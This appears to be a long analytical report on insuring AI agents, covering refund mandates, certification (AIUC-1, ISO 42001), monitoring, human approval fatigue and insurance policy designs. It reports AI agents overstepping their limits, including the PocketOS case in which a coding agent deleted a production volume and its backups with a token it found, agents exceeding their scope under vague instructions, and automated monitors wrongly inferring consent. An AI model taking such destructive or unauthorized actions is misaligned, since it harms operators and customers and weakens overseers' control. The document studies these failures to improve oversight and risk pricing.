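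The standard's size barely changed. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January version, which seem to correspond to the 51 requirements in the July text.

The theme for the second quarter was "Strengthening MCP security, agent permissions & third-party risk". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The July text has several controls on these subjects. For example, a company should restrict tool calls to approved functions and MCP servers. It may also limit permissions to the subtask that needs them and prevent an agent from silently inheriting wider permissions from the agent that assigned it the work.

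AIUC also publishes guidance on scoping an audit, in which it says the system's capabilities, architecture and deployment context together determine which requirements apply. A company whose agent makes payments should therefore find it hard to skip the requirements about payments. The company still has to tell the auditor that the agent makes payments, so the guidance works best when someone compares the company's description with the agent's credentials.

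Together, the year's revisions added more detail about permissions than about the wording of mandates. That is probably the right priority for preventing losses. It is less helpful to an insurer whose policy excludes acts outside the mandate, because that insurer will eventually have to argue about the wording.

### A certificate narrower than the deployment

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser identifies a different weakness, which is that the standard does not define an AI agent, so each vendor can choose what to call an agent and which of its agents to submit. The vendor can also choose which tools, data flows and deployment context the certificate covers.

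Suppose the retailer bought its agent from a software vendor, which had certified a version that could look up orders and issue refunds. The retailer then connects the agent to its customer accounts, and an impostor uses it to take over an account and spend $3,000 of store credit. The vendor's certificate was accurate, but the testers never tried to change an account because the version they tested couldn't do so.

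A company seeking certification benefits from describing a small system, because each extra tool could fail a test. The same company benefits from a broad description when it makes a claim under a policy with a scope-based exclusion. It could therefore hold a narrow certificate and a broad mandate for the same agent without making a false statement in either document.

An insurer that treated the vendor's certificate as proof of tight credentials could therefore underprice the policy. In the refund model, it would charge a retailer with a broad mandate and loose credentials $19,000 a year instead of the fair $28,500.

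Publicity makes this mistake easier to make. AIUC-1 applies to identified systems, but the announcements are usually about companies. *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (Gustafsson, 2026) says that "Lovable is now AIUC-1 certified" and that its product goes through new tests every quarter. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting software company described itself in November as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. Since July, certified companies have been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing in a registry of cloud providers' security controls, according to *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026). A buyer who sees the mark beside a company's name still has to find out which agent the auditors examined, and with which tools.

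Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, writes that companies with several agents typically certify the riskiest one first. That would largely prevent a vendor from certifying a harmless agent and advertising the result as if it covered all of them. It wouldn't prevent the vendor from leaving a dangerous tool out of the certification, or the customer from adding one later.

Zeltser tells buyers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses. He also recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An underwriter could make the same checks with little extra effort.

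AIUC accepts much of this. It proposed that the Financial Stability Board warn banks and other financial institutions that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that they have configured a particular use of AI properly. It also proposed a definition of an agent's "operating envelope", which would be a very precise mandate listing the agent's authorized tasks, users, data, tools, actions, limits and approval requirements. AIUC recommended the operating envelope for material or high-risk uses of AI in finance, but hasn't made it a requirement of AIUC-1.

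Trout and his co-authors don't expect a certificate to determine the price of a policy either. In their example, two certified agents, one trading for a brokerage and the other summarizing documents for a law firm, have completely different potential losses. They would like insurers to grade agents, much as the Insurance Services Office scores towns' fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5. Their score would reflect guardrails, monitoring, stress tests and governance. It could usefully also include how closely an agent's permissions match its mandate.

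### Who gains when an agent passes

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to a credit rating agency, which is paid by the companies whose debt it rates. This arrangement helped inflate ratings in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

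AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would share directly in any losses on the agents it certifies. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because a certifier that shares in the losses should be more careful than a rating agency, which didn't have to pay when a highly rated bond failed.

The strength of the reply depends on how much AIUC would lose. If AIUC had to pay the retailer's $1 million claim itself, it would have a strong reason to test carefully. If it only arranged the policy for another insurer, at a commission of 15 percent (an invented figure), it would earn $2,850 of the $19,000 premium and risk little more than that commission and the other insurer's goodwill. Keeping that goodwill might be the stronger incentive, since AIUC would struggle to arrange insurance if no insurer trusted its certificates.

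Sharing in losses would also do little to discourage narrow certificates. If the policy covered only the certified system, the operator would bear any loss caused by an uncertified tool, so AIUC could accept a narrow scope without expecting to pay for losses outside it. The founders' argument is more convincing about the quality of the tests than about how much they cover.

Vendors choose their own auditors, and Zeltser worries that competition for repeat business will reward firms that don't look too closely. He has seen auditors promise "fast and easy" reports under SOC 2, an older and widely used framework for auditing a company's general security controls. Vendors now have more auditors to choose from. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November, and BSI, a large certification company, advertises the same service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. More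 choice could make audits cheaper and better, or it could make lenient auditors easier to find.

In October 2026, AIUC launched a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, which the AICPA governs. This partly answers Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority, but AIUC would still profit from both the certificates and the insurance.

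### ISO 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures. A company can get a certificate from an accredited body that doesn't sell insurance. For example, Coalfire's *Augment Code Becomes First AI Coding Assistant to Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025) announces the first such certificate Coalfire issued after it was accredited.

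The standard treats narrow certificates more strictly. According to CertPro's *ISO 42001 Scope*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, a company must document and formally approve a statement of what its management system covers, and make it available to auditors. The auditors will question any scope that appears to leave out significant AI systems without a credible reason. A retailer with five agents would have to explain why it had left out the one that issues refunds.

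However, this statement describes which systems and activities the company manages under the standard, not what each agent may do. The retailer could meet the requirement by listing "the customer-service agent", whether that agent's mandate allowed refunds of up to $200 or of any amount. A good auditor might ask to see the mandate as part of the company's procedures. But Zeltser notes that the standard is aimed at the management system, not the agent's behavior, so an audit wouldn't necessarily test whether the agent would refuse a $201 refund.

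ISO 42001 is therefore best for checking that a company has assigned responsibility for its agents and hasn't forgotten any of them. AIUC-1 is better for checking whether a particular agent's permissions match its intended scope. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, which seems sensible, though even a company with both could have a mandate as vague as "reasonable steps".

### Records from the running agent

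An insurer could avoid some of these problems by monitoring the agent directly. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers obtain data on AI usage, such as the number of requests a company sends to a model or the amount of text the model processes. They compare this to the devices that car insurers use to record driving. Model providers already have much of the data, so insurers might get it through partnerships with them and spare the policyholder most of the work.

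Usage data would help an insurer charge heavy users more than light ones, but the insurer could learn almost nothing from it about what an agent is authorized to do. Approving a $6,000 refund might take the same amount of text as approving a $60 one, and the amount of text would not show whether the mandate allowed either refund.

For that, an insurer would need records of the agent's actions, including the amount of each refund, the credentials the agent used and any human approval. AIUC recommends that financial institutions rely on such records instead of a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. In the PocketOS case, for example, the cloud host's record that the agent had deleted a volume would be much better evidence than the agent's written confession about which rule it had broken.

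With action records, an insurer could discover that the retailer's agent had been issuing $300 refunds for six months under a $200 mandate. An annual audit might miss this, especially if the auditors looked mainly at policies and settings. But the retailer may have authorized the refunds by tolerating them, and an insurer that received the records and kept collecting premiums might struggle to argue later that the refunds were outside the agent's authority.

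## What do broad and vague mandates do to real oversight?

A good log shows what the retailer's agent did, but its readers also need to know what the retailer wanted the agent to do. The mandate therefore matters beyond insurance. Engineers use it to set permissions, monitoring staff to flag violations, managers to judge risky requests, and investigators to explain what went wrong.

Suppose the agent drops a decimal point and refunds $5,000 to a customer who paid $50.00. The retailer would want to stop this refund under any mandate, but the wording affects who is likely to notice it.

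| Job | "Refunds of up to $200" | "Refunds of any amount" | "Reasonable steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | Engineers cap refunds at $200 | Engineers have no reason to set a cap | Engineers choose a cap themselves, or set none |
| Flagging violations | The refund breaks a limit that software can check | The refund breaks no limit | Someone has to decide whether $5,000 was reasonable |
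| Approving risky acts | A manager knows that this is an exception | The agent has no need to ask | The manager has no limit to compare it with |
| Explaining an incident | The agent exceeded its limit and no cap stopped it | The agent did what the mandate allowed | People disagree about whether anyone broke a rule |

### Setting permissions

The retailer might broaden only the document it gives its insurer. Its engineers would keep an internal limit of $200 and enforce it in the payment system, which would reject the $5,000 refund. Oversight could then remain effective despite the broader wording, but the retailer would have two contradictory documents. A new engineer who found only the broad one might remove the cap in good faith.

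If the engineers set permissions from the broad document, they have no reason to cap refunds, and the $5,000 refund goes out. The broader mandate then lets the agent do more in practice, which raises the risk of a loss.

A vague mandate leaves the engineers to pick a number. If they pick a sensible one and enforce it, the vague wording may do little harm. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found some evidence for this by auditing the written policies in a test where AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Three models attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. The airline policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights but let any customer upgrade to a better cabin. It didn't address whether a customer could upgrade and then change the flight, and the agents sometimes allowed this and sometimes refused.

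Ambiguities of this kind affected seven of the airline tasks. The retail policy's two ambiguities affected none, because the retail software rejected the doubtful acts regardless of how the agent interpreted the policy. The airline rules were also much more complicated, so Cao can't tell how much of the difference came from the software.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* gives similar advice. It describes five levels of maturity, and at the lowest, companies rely on the agent's own reasoning to keep it within its limits. It also warns that when a register of approved tools exists only as a document, agents go on using tools nobody has reviewed.

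Many companies seem to have given agents more access than they meant to. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 74 percent of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Its sponsor, Aembit, sells software for controlling such access.

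Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that, in a larger survey of 445 professionals, agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 percent of organizations. A later Cloud Security Alliance article specifies that this happened "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8 percent said it never happened. Zenity, an AI security company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, which sells access controls, 80 percent of companies reported that their agents had taken unintended actions, and 39 percent reported that agents had accessed systems without authorization.

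The sponsors have an interest in alarming results, and it is also unclear what respondents meant by "intended". Only 31 percent of organizations in the Zenity survey had formally adopted a policy on agents, so presumably many respondents were comparing their agents with unwritten expectations. If companies wrote broader mandates and judged agents against those, the 53 percent figure could fall without any agent behaving differently.

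### Flagging violations

Suppose the retailer's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and 40 of them exceed $200, including the $5,000 one. The monitoring software records 40 violations under the narrow mandate and none under the broad one. A manager who read only the monthly count would think the agent had improved, even though it issued the same refunds.

The retailer could still look for bad refunds in other ways. A rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price would catch the $5,000 refund under any of the three mandates. It would also catch a $150 refund on a $50 order, which the $200 limit allows. But someone has to think of that rule, and people have no added reason to do so when the mandate allows refunds of any amount.

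Software can compare two numbers much more easily than it can judge whether an agent took "reasonable steps". In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which an agent's provider promises that the agent will obey certain rules, and sets aside money for users in case it doesn't. A program settles each claim by checking the agent's log, so the scheme works only for objective rules, such as never sending money to a particular account, and not for rules like "never send money to people I don't like". It could therefore cover a $200 limit but not a requirement to take "reasonable steps".

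Even with objective rules, the program found a violation in only 63.6 percent of the test runs that contained one. It often failed because the user's authorization was hard to pick out from ordinary conversation. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record authorizations and other security details as structured data, detection rose to 79.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. A precise mandate therefore helps most when the log also records who authorized what.

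Agents also commit more violations for monitors to find when their limits are unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks in 20,160 runs. Each task had one complete set of instructions and several versions with something unclear or missing.

| Constraints in the instructions | Runs that completed the task | Runs that obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|
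| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Left out | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The bottom row partly reflects the scoring, because an agent can obey a rule it has never seen only by luck. The middle row is closer to a vague mandate, and it shows a fall from 98.7 to 46.6 percent. Completion hardly changed, so a manager who checked only whether the agent finished its work would have missed the problem.

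The effect of a vague instruction also depends on which part is vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of 69 software maintenance jobs to produce 2,208 prompts. When a prompt named the exact object to change, agents that acted went beyond the proper scope in 31 percent of runs. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", they did so in 87 percent. Vagueness about the intended action had a weaker effect, raising the share from 47 to 66 percent. Agents were no more careful when a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

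Most of these agents ran on small, now outdated models, and they worked without human approval, so the percentages may not apply to today's best agents. Still, the pattern suggests that the retailer should list the accounts and payment tools its agent may use before it defines "reasonable".

A monitor that uses a language model can apply vague rules, but it may infer permission that the user didn't give. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the company's coding agent. The check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had attempted dangerous actions that the user hadn't authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, which didn't clearly permit it to overwrite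 the code's shared history. Similarly, a monitor might recognize a $5,000 refund as unusual but accept "resolve customer complaints" as permission for it.

Precise wording can be lost when a rule is translated into a formal check for a monitor. In one case in *VIGIL* (2026), a rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar. The model that translated it dropped the word "bulk", and the monitor then flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

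A clear rule also does little if the agent can't see the facts the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 risky requests. Users had approved the requests, but company policy prohibited them because of facts the models couldn't see. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases. The retailer could prohibit refunds to customers under investigation for fraud, but the agent would need access to the list of investigations to follow that rule.

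### Approving risky acts

A vague mandate leaves much of the decision to the person who approves each request. If that person sees only "Refund $5,000? Approve or deny", they might not learn that the customer paid $50.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such details help. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

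| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

The last improvement could be due to chance. The improvement from showing the original instructions and log is more relevant here, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the log. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", so a reviewer who learned that the attachment contained individual invoices could see the problem. A reviewer who saw "reasonable steps" above the $5,000 request would learn much less.

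More information doesn't always improve decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

People also approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of its coding agent's requests, up from the 93 percent Anthropic had reported earlier. A high approval rate could mean only that most requests were harmless. To test this, a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

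Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been. But the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain what the command would do.

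People avoid deciding in advance when they can. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group wrote its own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, which postpones the decision much as a vague mandate does.

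The rule-writing group blocked about 40 percent of the unwanted acts, compared with about 60 percent for people who had no rules and approved every act separately. Of the 148 unwanted acts that went ahead in the rule-writing group, a person had approved 133. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly randomized. Participants in all the groups felt highly in control, which suggests that a company can't judge its oversight by asking the reviewers.

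The number of requests matters as much as their wording. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling, not experiments on people, to argue that sending a tired reviewer more requests can make oversight worse. Its opening example compares a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. At 33 seconds per request, the time for the best-organized display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer would need under three minutes for five requests and more than four and a half hours for five hundred.

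Insurers may nevertheless ask for human approval. Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* quotes a list of recommended controls from the head of cyber portfolio underwriting at the insurer Coalition, which begins with human oversight. Insurers may also want that oversight documented, as Zhu's specimen clause requires. The documentation is easy to check, but a record that a manager clicked "approve" doesn't show that the manager read the request.

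A scope-based rule could make this worse. If a manager approves the $5,000 refund without reading it, the click is still good evidence that the retailer authorized it, so the insurer may have to pay. This gives the retailer a reason to collect approvals, but much less reason to make sure managers review refunds carefully. To check how carefully they do, an insurer could measure how long managers spend on each approval, or plant an obviously wrong refund and see who catches it.

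Approvals given out of fatigue could also widen the agent's authority over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle agents' requests. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The law of agency may not make the same allowance, since refunds that the retailer tolerates can count as authorized whether or not anyone was paying attention.

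### Explaining an incident

After the $5,000 refund, an investigator has to establish who or what issued it, which can be hard. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 percent of organizations in the Aembit survey couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Li adds that agents don't always behave the same way twice, so rerunning the task may not reproduce the mistake.

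The investigator then has to establish who was responsible. Under the $200 mandate, the investigator can trace two failures, the agent's attempt and the missing cap. Under the broad mandate, the agent broke no rule, but the investigator can at least ask who signed a document allowing refunds of any amount. A vague mandate makes it easier for everyone to avoid blame. The manager can argue that $5,000 was obviously unreasonable, and the engineer can reply that nobody gave them a limit.

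A retailer that shows its insurer a broad mandate but sets a tight internal limit has a harder time. Suppose a software update disables the $200 limit and the $5,000 refund goes through. The retailer tells its insurer that the refund was authorized, while its engineers report that it breached the limit. The insurer will probably ask for the internal limit and argue that it was the real mandate. The engineers' report is more useful for preventing another loss, but the claim gives the retailer a reason not to want it in writing.

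### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account of the PocketOS deletion is by the company's founder, Crane. He isn't neutral, since he blames two suppliers and had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote it.

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. When the agent asked to delete the storage volume, Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, deleted it without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so it deleted those too, and the most recent backup left was three months old.

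The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

Besides the rule about git commands, the agent quoted a rule against guessing. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, the test copy of the system where it was working. If this is true, a mandate to "work only in staging" might not have stopped it, because it would have believed it was complying. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, though.

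According to Crane, the access token for web domains could delete the volume because every Railway token could perform any operation, and Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. PocketOS therefore couldn't have limited the token to fit a narrow mandate, but it could have kept the token where the agent couldn't find it. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do.

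Ji and colleagues attribute the PocketOS deletion partly to an instruction that didn't enforce the staging-only limit. Their results suggest that agents are more likely to stay within bounds when a rule names the object it covers, so a rule that named storage volumes might have helped. But the agent had already ignored a blunt rule against guessing. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, offer restricted tokens and store backups separately.

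Any of these measures would probably have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful. A better mandate would have helped mainly afterwards, by leaving less room to argue about whether the agent had broken a rule. It might also have prompted someone to check which credentials the agent could reach, although Railway gave no warning of what the token allowed.

### When a flexible mandate is safer

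A precise list of permitted actions can be worse than a general instruction when something unexpected happens. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a $450 heater because it can catch fire. The retailer wants customers to stop using it immediately, but its agent can't refund them because its mandate limits refunds to $200. An agent with a mandate to take "reasonable steps" could send the refund and a warning the same day.

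Lists of prohibited acts have gaps too, as the PocketOS rule about git shows. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of risky permission rules will inevitably be incomplete. Its automated check therefore relies partly on general principles, such as judging a command by what it would do rather than how it is worded. That check caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and it did as well late in a session as early on. This is good evidence that a flexible standard can work when the reviewer doesn't get tired.

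People can also use judgment well when they are asked about something that matters. Anthropic's users approved almost every individual request, but they rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work. A retailer might therefore get better oversight by asking a manager to approve a policy for the heater recall than by asking about each of 800 refunds. It also helps if the manager can change a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that can hand a proposed action back to a person, who may change its details, such as correcting an amount from $5,000 to $50.

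But a flexible mandate depends on the agent recognizing when to ask, and agents often don't. When Huang and colleagues made instructions unclear, agents asked for clarification in roughly 9 to 11 percent of runs in three of the four software setups, and 27 percent in the fourth. The researchers estimated that complete answers to those questions would have raised compliance with unclear or missing constraints to only about 30 percent. Ji and colleagues found that agents were more likely to ask when they didn't know which object the user meant, but not consistently more likely when the intended action was vague.

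The payment system can instead hold every refund above $200 until a manager has reviewed it, and the retailer can keep "reasonable steps" as guidance for the manager. With 40 such refunds a month, the manager would review about two per working day and have time to notice that a customer who paid $50 was about to receive $5,000. If there were 500 a day, the manager would probably approve them with little or no checking.

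## Which policy designs would reward a narrow and accurate mandate?

If the retailer's policy excludes acts outside the mandate, holding refunds above $200 for a manager should save the retailer money, because it would otherwise bear many of the losses from those refunds itself. But in the refund model, rewriting the mandate to allow any refund could save up to $5,000 a year and takes far less work. An insurer that wants narrow, accurate mandates has to make sure that operators save more by enforcing real limits than by broadening the wording.

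### Charge for what the agent can do

An insurer could base the premium on the agent's permissions instead of the mandate. It would also have to drop the exclusion, because otherwise the retailer could still broaden the mandate's wording without paying a higher premium.

Without the exclusion, the insurer covers the whole expected loss, so a fair premium is $20,000 a year with tight credentials and $30,000 with loose ones. An engineer who wants loose credentials now has to justify an extra $10,000 a year in premium. Rewording the mandate changes neither the premium nor the cover, so the retailer may as well write a mandate its staff can use.

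Zhu, who would base premiums partly on autonomy, describes a scale that runs from assistants that only draft text, through copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, to agents that carry out transactions or control machinery. This measures what an agent could do. Xu and colleagues mainly price what it did, using the record of its actions, or trace. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, has four steps:

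1. Software sorts each recorded action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting.
2. It scores the action for irreversibility, reach, uncertainty, timing and how clearly a log would tie a loss to the agent. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
3. It blends the average score with the worst scores and converts the result into a chance of loss.
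4. It multiplies that chance by the likely loss for the particular customer, after the deductible, the policy limit and a discount for weak evidence.

In one example, an agent repairs date-handling code and then updates a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.08, and the database update scores 0.62. The method estimates a 22 percent chance of loss, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

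Xu and colleagues greatly reduced pricing error on simulated traces, partly because the simulation generated each agent's actions from the same hidden failure rate that the prices had to reflect. The method did less well at predicting failures in 5,000 real traces from coding agents. Given one failed task and one successful one, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

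The researchers also tested when a person should step in, using 1,000 real traces and estimating the losses with their own rules. Reviewing a task only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review meant reviewing 18.8 percent of tasks, and it cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. Stepping in whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool meant reviewing 25.7 percent of tasks and left larger losses.

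Accurate premiums alone left those losses unchanged. But the agents' behavior was fixed in advance, so the test couldn't show whether a higher premium would lead an operator to tighten its credentials. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules for ranking risks more than it supports the dollar amounts. In the audit, the reasoning behind the loss was fully endorsed in only 53.7 percent of cases.

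Traces also don't show authority that an agent has never used. A log of the PocketOS agent's earlier work might have looked harmless, even though the agent could reach a token that allowed it to delete the company's data. An insurer therefore needs to inspect permissions as well, especially irreversible ones, which mattered most in Xu and colleagues' rankings. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes an extra premium for irreversible authority.

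Operators could game a charge that depends on use. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagines an insurer that charges nothing for refunds up to $100 and half of any amount above that. An operator could pay out $1,000 as ten $100 refunds in separate sessions and owe nothing. If the insurer instead adds up all the refunds under one owner's control and charges half the total, the operator owes $500 however it splits the $1,000.

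### Exclude part of the loss

An insurer could keep the exclusion but apply it to only part of each loss. In the refund model, before any change in the premium:

gain from broader wording = operator's share × *p* × *L* × (*q* narrow − *q* broad)

If the retailer bears all of a loss outside the mandate, the gain is 100% × 2% × $1 million × (30% − 5%), or $5,000 a year. If it bears 20 percent, the gain is $1,000.

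The drawback is that the operator faces a weaker penalty for letting the agent stray from its mandate. Suppose the retailer loosens the agent's credentials, which adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss, and the insurer doesn't notice unless it bases the premium on the agent's permissions.

| Policy term | Gain from broader wording | Retailer's share of the extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer bears all of a loss outside the mandate | $5,000 | Up to $10,000 with the narrow mandate, $500 with the broad one |
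| Retailer bears 20% of a loss outside the mandate | $1,000 | Up to $2,000 with the narrow mandate, $100 with the broad one |
| Retailer bears 20% of every loss | $0 | $2,000 with either mandate |
| No exclusion, and the premium follows permissions | $0 | $10,000, through the premium |

The total exclusion is the strictest only if the retailer keeps its narrow mandate. If the insurer charges $2,000 more for the broad mandate, the retailer still gains $3,000 by switching to it under the total exclusion, and then bears only $500 of the extra loss. Under the partial exclusion, switching would cost the retailer $1,000 more than it saves, so it keeps the narrow mandate and bears up to $2,000 of the extra loss. The milder partial exclusion therefore gives the retailer more reason to refuse the wider credentials.

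A partial exclusion also makes vague wording less useful. In the $1 million dispute over "reasonable steps", the insurer would pay $800,000 under either reading, leaving $200,000 to argue about. A 60 percent chance of winning the $200,000 is worth $120,000, less than the $150,000 cost of suing. To justify suing, the retailer would need a better than 75 percent chance of winning, compared with 15 percent under the total exclusion.

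This protection would raise the retailer's fair premium for the narrow mandate from $14,000 to $18,800, because the insurer would also cover most losses outside that mandate.

Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler design for coding and web agents, in which the customer bears 20 percent of every covered loss, however the mandate is worded. The drawback is that a retailer whose agent stayed within its limits pays the same share as one whose agent ignored them.

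### Keep cover alive outside the mandate

The retailer might declare a broad mandate because it can't predict what the agent will need to do. Marine insurers deal with similar uncertainty by letting a shipowner leave the agreed waters after giving notice and agreeing to pay more.

The retailer could use such a clause for its heater recall. Suppose the insurer charges $300 to cover refunds of up to $450 on that model for two weeks, while the broad mandate adds $5,000 to the yearly premium. The broad mandate would be cheaper only if the retailer had at least 17 such emergencies a year. The retailer can therefore keep the $200 limit without leaving customers with dangerous heaters.

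The policy should include the price, or a formula for it, because a retailer can't easily shop around during a recall. As in marine insurance, the notice should come before the act.

Xu and colleagues take a harsher approach to changes of use. They would require customers to disclose an agent's type of work, autonomy and transaction limits. They say that moving a general coding agent into medical, financial or legal decisions without an endorsement should "void or modify coverage". Modifying the cover could mean charging more for the new work, but voiding it would again give the retailer a reason to describe the agent as broadly as possible from the start.

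Waiting for an underwriter would defeat the purpose of many agents. For routine requests, the software that stops the agent at its limit could also give the notice and quote the price.

### Let permissions define the mandate

The policy could define an authorized act as any act that the agent's enforced permissions allowed and its log recorded. The retailer could then broaden its mandate only by giving the agent more access. The definition would exclude vague wording such as "reasonable steps", because a payment system cannot enforce a limit without a number.

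The pricing software in *Insuring Every Action*, also by Chen, could support such a policy. The agent has no login to the payment system, so it proposes a refund to the software, which issues a signed token for that action if enough of the reserve budget remains. If the relevant data changes before the agent's request goes through, the token stops working. The software records every decision in a log that can be added to but not edited, which the insurer can use to settle claims.

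Chen tested the method on five simulated customer-service cases, counting losses from both wrongly refusing and wrongly paying customers. With no controls, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each action reduced it only to $287 while allowing about 75 percent of the agent's authority, weighted by the importance of each action. At one budget setting, the pricing software reduced the loss to $147 while allowing 77 percent. With a large enough budget, it allowed everything, and the loss returned to its original level. These simulations can't show how the software would perform in a real shop, but in them the budget mattered as much as the software.

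This definition rewards accuracy more than narrowness. If the retailer gives its agent unlimited refund authority, every refund is authorized and the insurer has to pay. The insurer would need to base the premium partly on the permissions granted. It would also have to cover surprises such as the PocketOS deletion, which seems fair to a customer who made an honest mistake but expensive for an insurer that hadn't checked the credentials.

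Permissions don't limit what an agent promises, such as the British chatbot's 80 percent discount, so the policy would need a separate rule for promises. An agent could also get around Chen's software, for example by finding a working credential in an unrelated file, so the retailer would have to keep every other credential out of its reach.

### Pay injured people first

In the $3,000 store-credit example, the customer has no say in how the retailer words its mandate. The insurer could pay the customer even if the retailer had understated the agent's permissions, then recover the money from the retailer. Compulsory motor insurance in Britain works in a broadly similar way. The insurer often has to pay an injured person even if it could have refused the driver's own claim, and it can sometimes recover the money from the driver.

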